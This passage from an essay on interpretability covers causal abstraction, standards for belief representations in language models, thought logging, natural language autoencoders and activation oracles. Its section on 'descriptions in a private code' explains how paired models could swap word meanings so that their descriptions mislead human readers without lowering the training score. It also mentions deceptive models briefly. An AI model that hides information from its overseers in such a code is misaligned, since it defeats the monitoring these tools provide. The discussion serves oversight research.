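Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem. They are even willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under a very contrived mapping, since the mapping would in principle let us control the network. But they deny that such a mapping would explain the network well, because we usually want to know what a network will do in cases we haven't tested.

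Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If she does so by checking whether each pair matches, she should also manage with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, we would conclude that she had learned something narrower. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where researchers used linear mappings to locate the steps of an algorithm. In a task about whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, locating those steps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar currencies. The contrived mappings that fail on new names would not pass this test.

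This test is useful to an overseer who doesn't know the truth about the world, because she compares the algorithm's predictions with what the network does, which she can always observe. However, she has to propose the algorithm first. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have no systematic way to choose candidate algorithms, and it would be especially hard to think of one for a concept that people don't have.

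A simpler rule would be to allow only linear mappings. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the linear mapping's score rose as the 410-million-parameter model improved, whereas the complex mappings succeeded before the model had learned anything. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may also have supplied part of the solution. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports more direct evidence of this problem, including an experiment in which a linear mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible mapping.

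Interventions can also disturb a network in unintended ways. *Position* (2026), an audit of research in the field, lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, including that copying activations from another run doesn't switch on a normally inactive pathway. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every corresponding intervention, that doesn't show where in the network each step happens.

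Mistakes cause another difficulty. Suppose a network solves the matching puzzle except that it treats one particular triangle and square as the same shape. An algorithm that checks whether shapes match will mispredict some of the network's answers. A rival algorithm, which checks whether shapes "match or are that triangle and that square", predicts them all. On that interpretation, the network's intermediate state is never wrong. To say that the network made a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues think we can justify this preference if simpler algorithms predict better in general, but the interventions alone don't justify it.

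### Four standards for a belief

Causal abstraction applies to any step in a calculation, whereas *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) asks when an internal state should count as a belief. Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to report what they think. This doesn't work with a language model, but researchers can see and change its activations. The paper proposes four standards for belief, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

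**Coherence** requires the state to obey the rules of logic or probability, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak by itself, because properties other than truth behave in much the same way, such as being true in some other possible world or being believed by most Westerners.

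Stricter logical checks would sometimes expose the second example. Of five people, two might believe only that the letter is angry, two only that it is sarcastic, and one both. A majority then believes each statement, but only one person believes "The letter is angry and sarcastic". A state that tracks majority opinion would therefore violate the conjunction rule, while one that tracks what is true in some imaginary world never would.

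**Accuracy** deals with the imaginary world by requiring the state to be right about things the model should know. Researchers have to test this on questions with settled answers, where popular opinion is usually right too, so accuracy is weak evidence about disputed questions. It also depends on the choice of sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, from over 80% on common facts.

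**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. If it does, researchers can develop the method where they know the answers and use it where they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against a strong form of uniformity. The direction in the activations that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Better methods might still find a more complicated pattern that holds across subjects. But uniformity wouldn't rule out a method that reads popular opinion, because people have opinions on every subject.

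**Use** requires the model to rely on the state as a person relies on a belief. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper into the rain. If we change its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should stop giving that advice. This is the standard that could separate truth from opinion, because a state for popular opinion should matter when the model predicts what people will write, while a state for truth should matter when it has to make something work, such as a computer program.

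Testing how a model uses a belief is difficult because the belief's effect depends on what the model is trying to do. If we change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, we expect it to write "is" instead of "are". If we change a belief, we often don't know what to expect. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would use them differently.

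### Beliefs and goals

Chalmers explains why an interpretation has to cover more than single concepts. If a network's patterns for "kill" and "humans" are both active, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We need to know the whole *proposition*, which is what a complete sentence expresses. We also need to know the network's *attitude* to it. For example, the network could believe that a war has started, want that to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers uses the term *propositional interpretability* for the attempt to find both the proposition and the attitude.

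Interventions can sometimes reveal whether a state works like a belief or a goal. In his thermostat example, the room is at 60 degrees and the target is 70, so the heating is on. Changing the state for the current temperature to 80 turns the heating off, but changing the state for the target to 80 leaves it on. These effects show that the first state works like a belief and the second like a goal. In a language model, we would have to find both kinds of state at once, because a belief's effects depend on the model's goals.

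Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of the most relevant attitudes in an AI system. Activations would provide only part of this record, since he expects them to hold currently active attitudes, while the weights hold beliefs the model isn't using. He also allows for map-like representations, which may not correspond to any one sentence. These can be accurate or inaccurate, but it is unclear what the negation of a map would be. Someone would have to translate the map into sentences before an overseer could apply the negation rule, and the translation might be wrong.

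### Descriptions in a private code

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two models. The first describes an activation a in English as D(a), and the second rebuilds the activation from that description as R(D(a)). Training rewards the pair for making R(D(a)) close to a, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the words in the description keep their ordinary meanings.

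Now let π exchange "dog" and "cat" wherever they occur. If the first model applies π to all its descriptions, and the second model undoes the exchange before rebuilding, the result is

R(π⁻¹(π(D(a)))) = R(D(a)).

The second model undoes the change, so the score is exactly the same, but every description of a dog now mentions a cat. As with Putnam's permutation, this works for any one-to-one recoding of texts, so the descriptions could even be fluent sentences about something unrelated.

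Something besides the score has to tie the words to English, such as the model's starting point. If a model already writes English, training doesn't encourage it to swap "dog" and "cat" unless the swap improves the score. But training may gradually favour odd uses of words that carry extra information, and a reader could easily miss them. Comparing a description with the text the model was processing can show only that the description is implausible, as with the baking recipe described as being about dogs.

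An intervention would be a better test. Suppose a researcher changes "dog" to "cat" in the description, has the second model rebuild the activation, and puts the result back into the original network. If the words have their ordinary meanings, the network should start writing about cats. If the two models have exchanged the words, it will write about dogs. The network's English output therefore reveals the exchange, provided the researcher knows what should change.

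Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues trained to answer questions about activations, have a stronger connection to English because their training included correct answers. But they still have the usual problem with labelled examples, which is that an oracle could become a kind of human simulator. Activations carry a lot of information about the text a model has just read, so the oracle could reconstruct the text and answer as a sensible reader would. To check for this, researchers could change what the model represents without changing the text, and see whether the oracle's answer changes.

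*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly classes automatic descriptions of features as evidence about what a feature is associated with. The claim that the feature corresponds to the concept in its description is much stronger. Even with interventions, researchers are usually left with several explanations that fit the evidence.

### Following a representation through training

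How an internal state came about is also evidence of what it means. The alignment writer who compared training a reporter to searching for a logical interpretation suggested starting that training much earlier, while the predictor is still learning. The idea comes from theories on which a name's history helps fix what it refers to. For example, astronomers named Neptune in 1846, and someone who knew only how the word fits with other words might not be able to work out which planet it names.

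Under the proposal, experts would interpret large and small pieces of the predictor, and researchers would train a reporter to give the same interpretations. For each piece, the reporter would receive the piece's current weights, its activations on various inputs, its earlier states, and the reporter's own interpretations of those states. It would also receive the past, present and future training data. If researchers knew that the predictor was about to learn from pictures of cats, they could watch for a new cat detector, label it when it appeared, and follow it as the network changed. The writer hoped that people could fully interpret the network while it was still simple and keep their understanding up to date as it grew.

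The training history would rule out some interpretations that fit the finished network equally well, because two patterns might play the same role at the end of training but have appeared at different times, in response to different data. The reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made. A network might also reorganise its concepts so much during training that the old labels no longer applied.

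There is a little evidence about how easy it would be to follow representations through training. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rise in the linear mapping's score showed roughly when the relevant step appeared. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) finds that in real networks, the directions that encode a concept can become better aligned with one another during training and then less so, and that they seldom align perfectly. A label from one stage might therefore fit less well at a later one. Neither study tests whether a record of training would help anyone interpret the finished network. Herrmann and Levinstein chose not to require beliefs to be stable during training, partly because methods for comparing them over time were still undeveloped.

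The history also has to contain the right distinctions. If a predictor first learns about diamonds from videos in which every diamond is real and in plain view, researchers can't tell from the new pattern's first appearance whether it stands for diamonds or for images of diamonds. They could include videos in which a diamond is hidden and later reappears, or in which a glass copy breaks. But they would have to think of those cases before training, when they may not yet know which distinctions matter.
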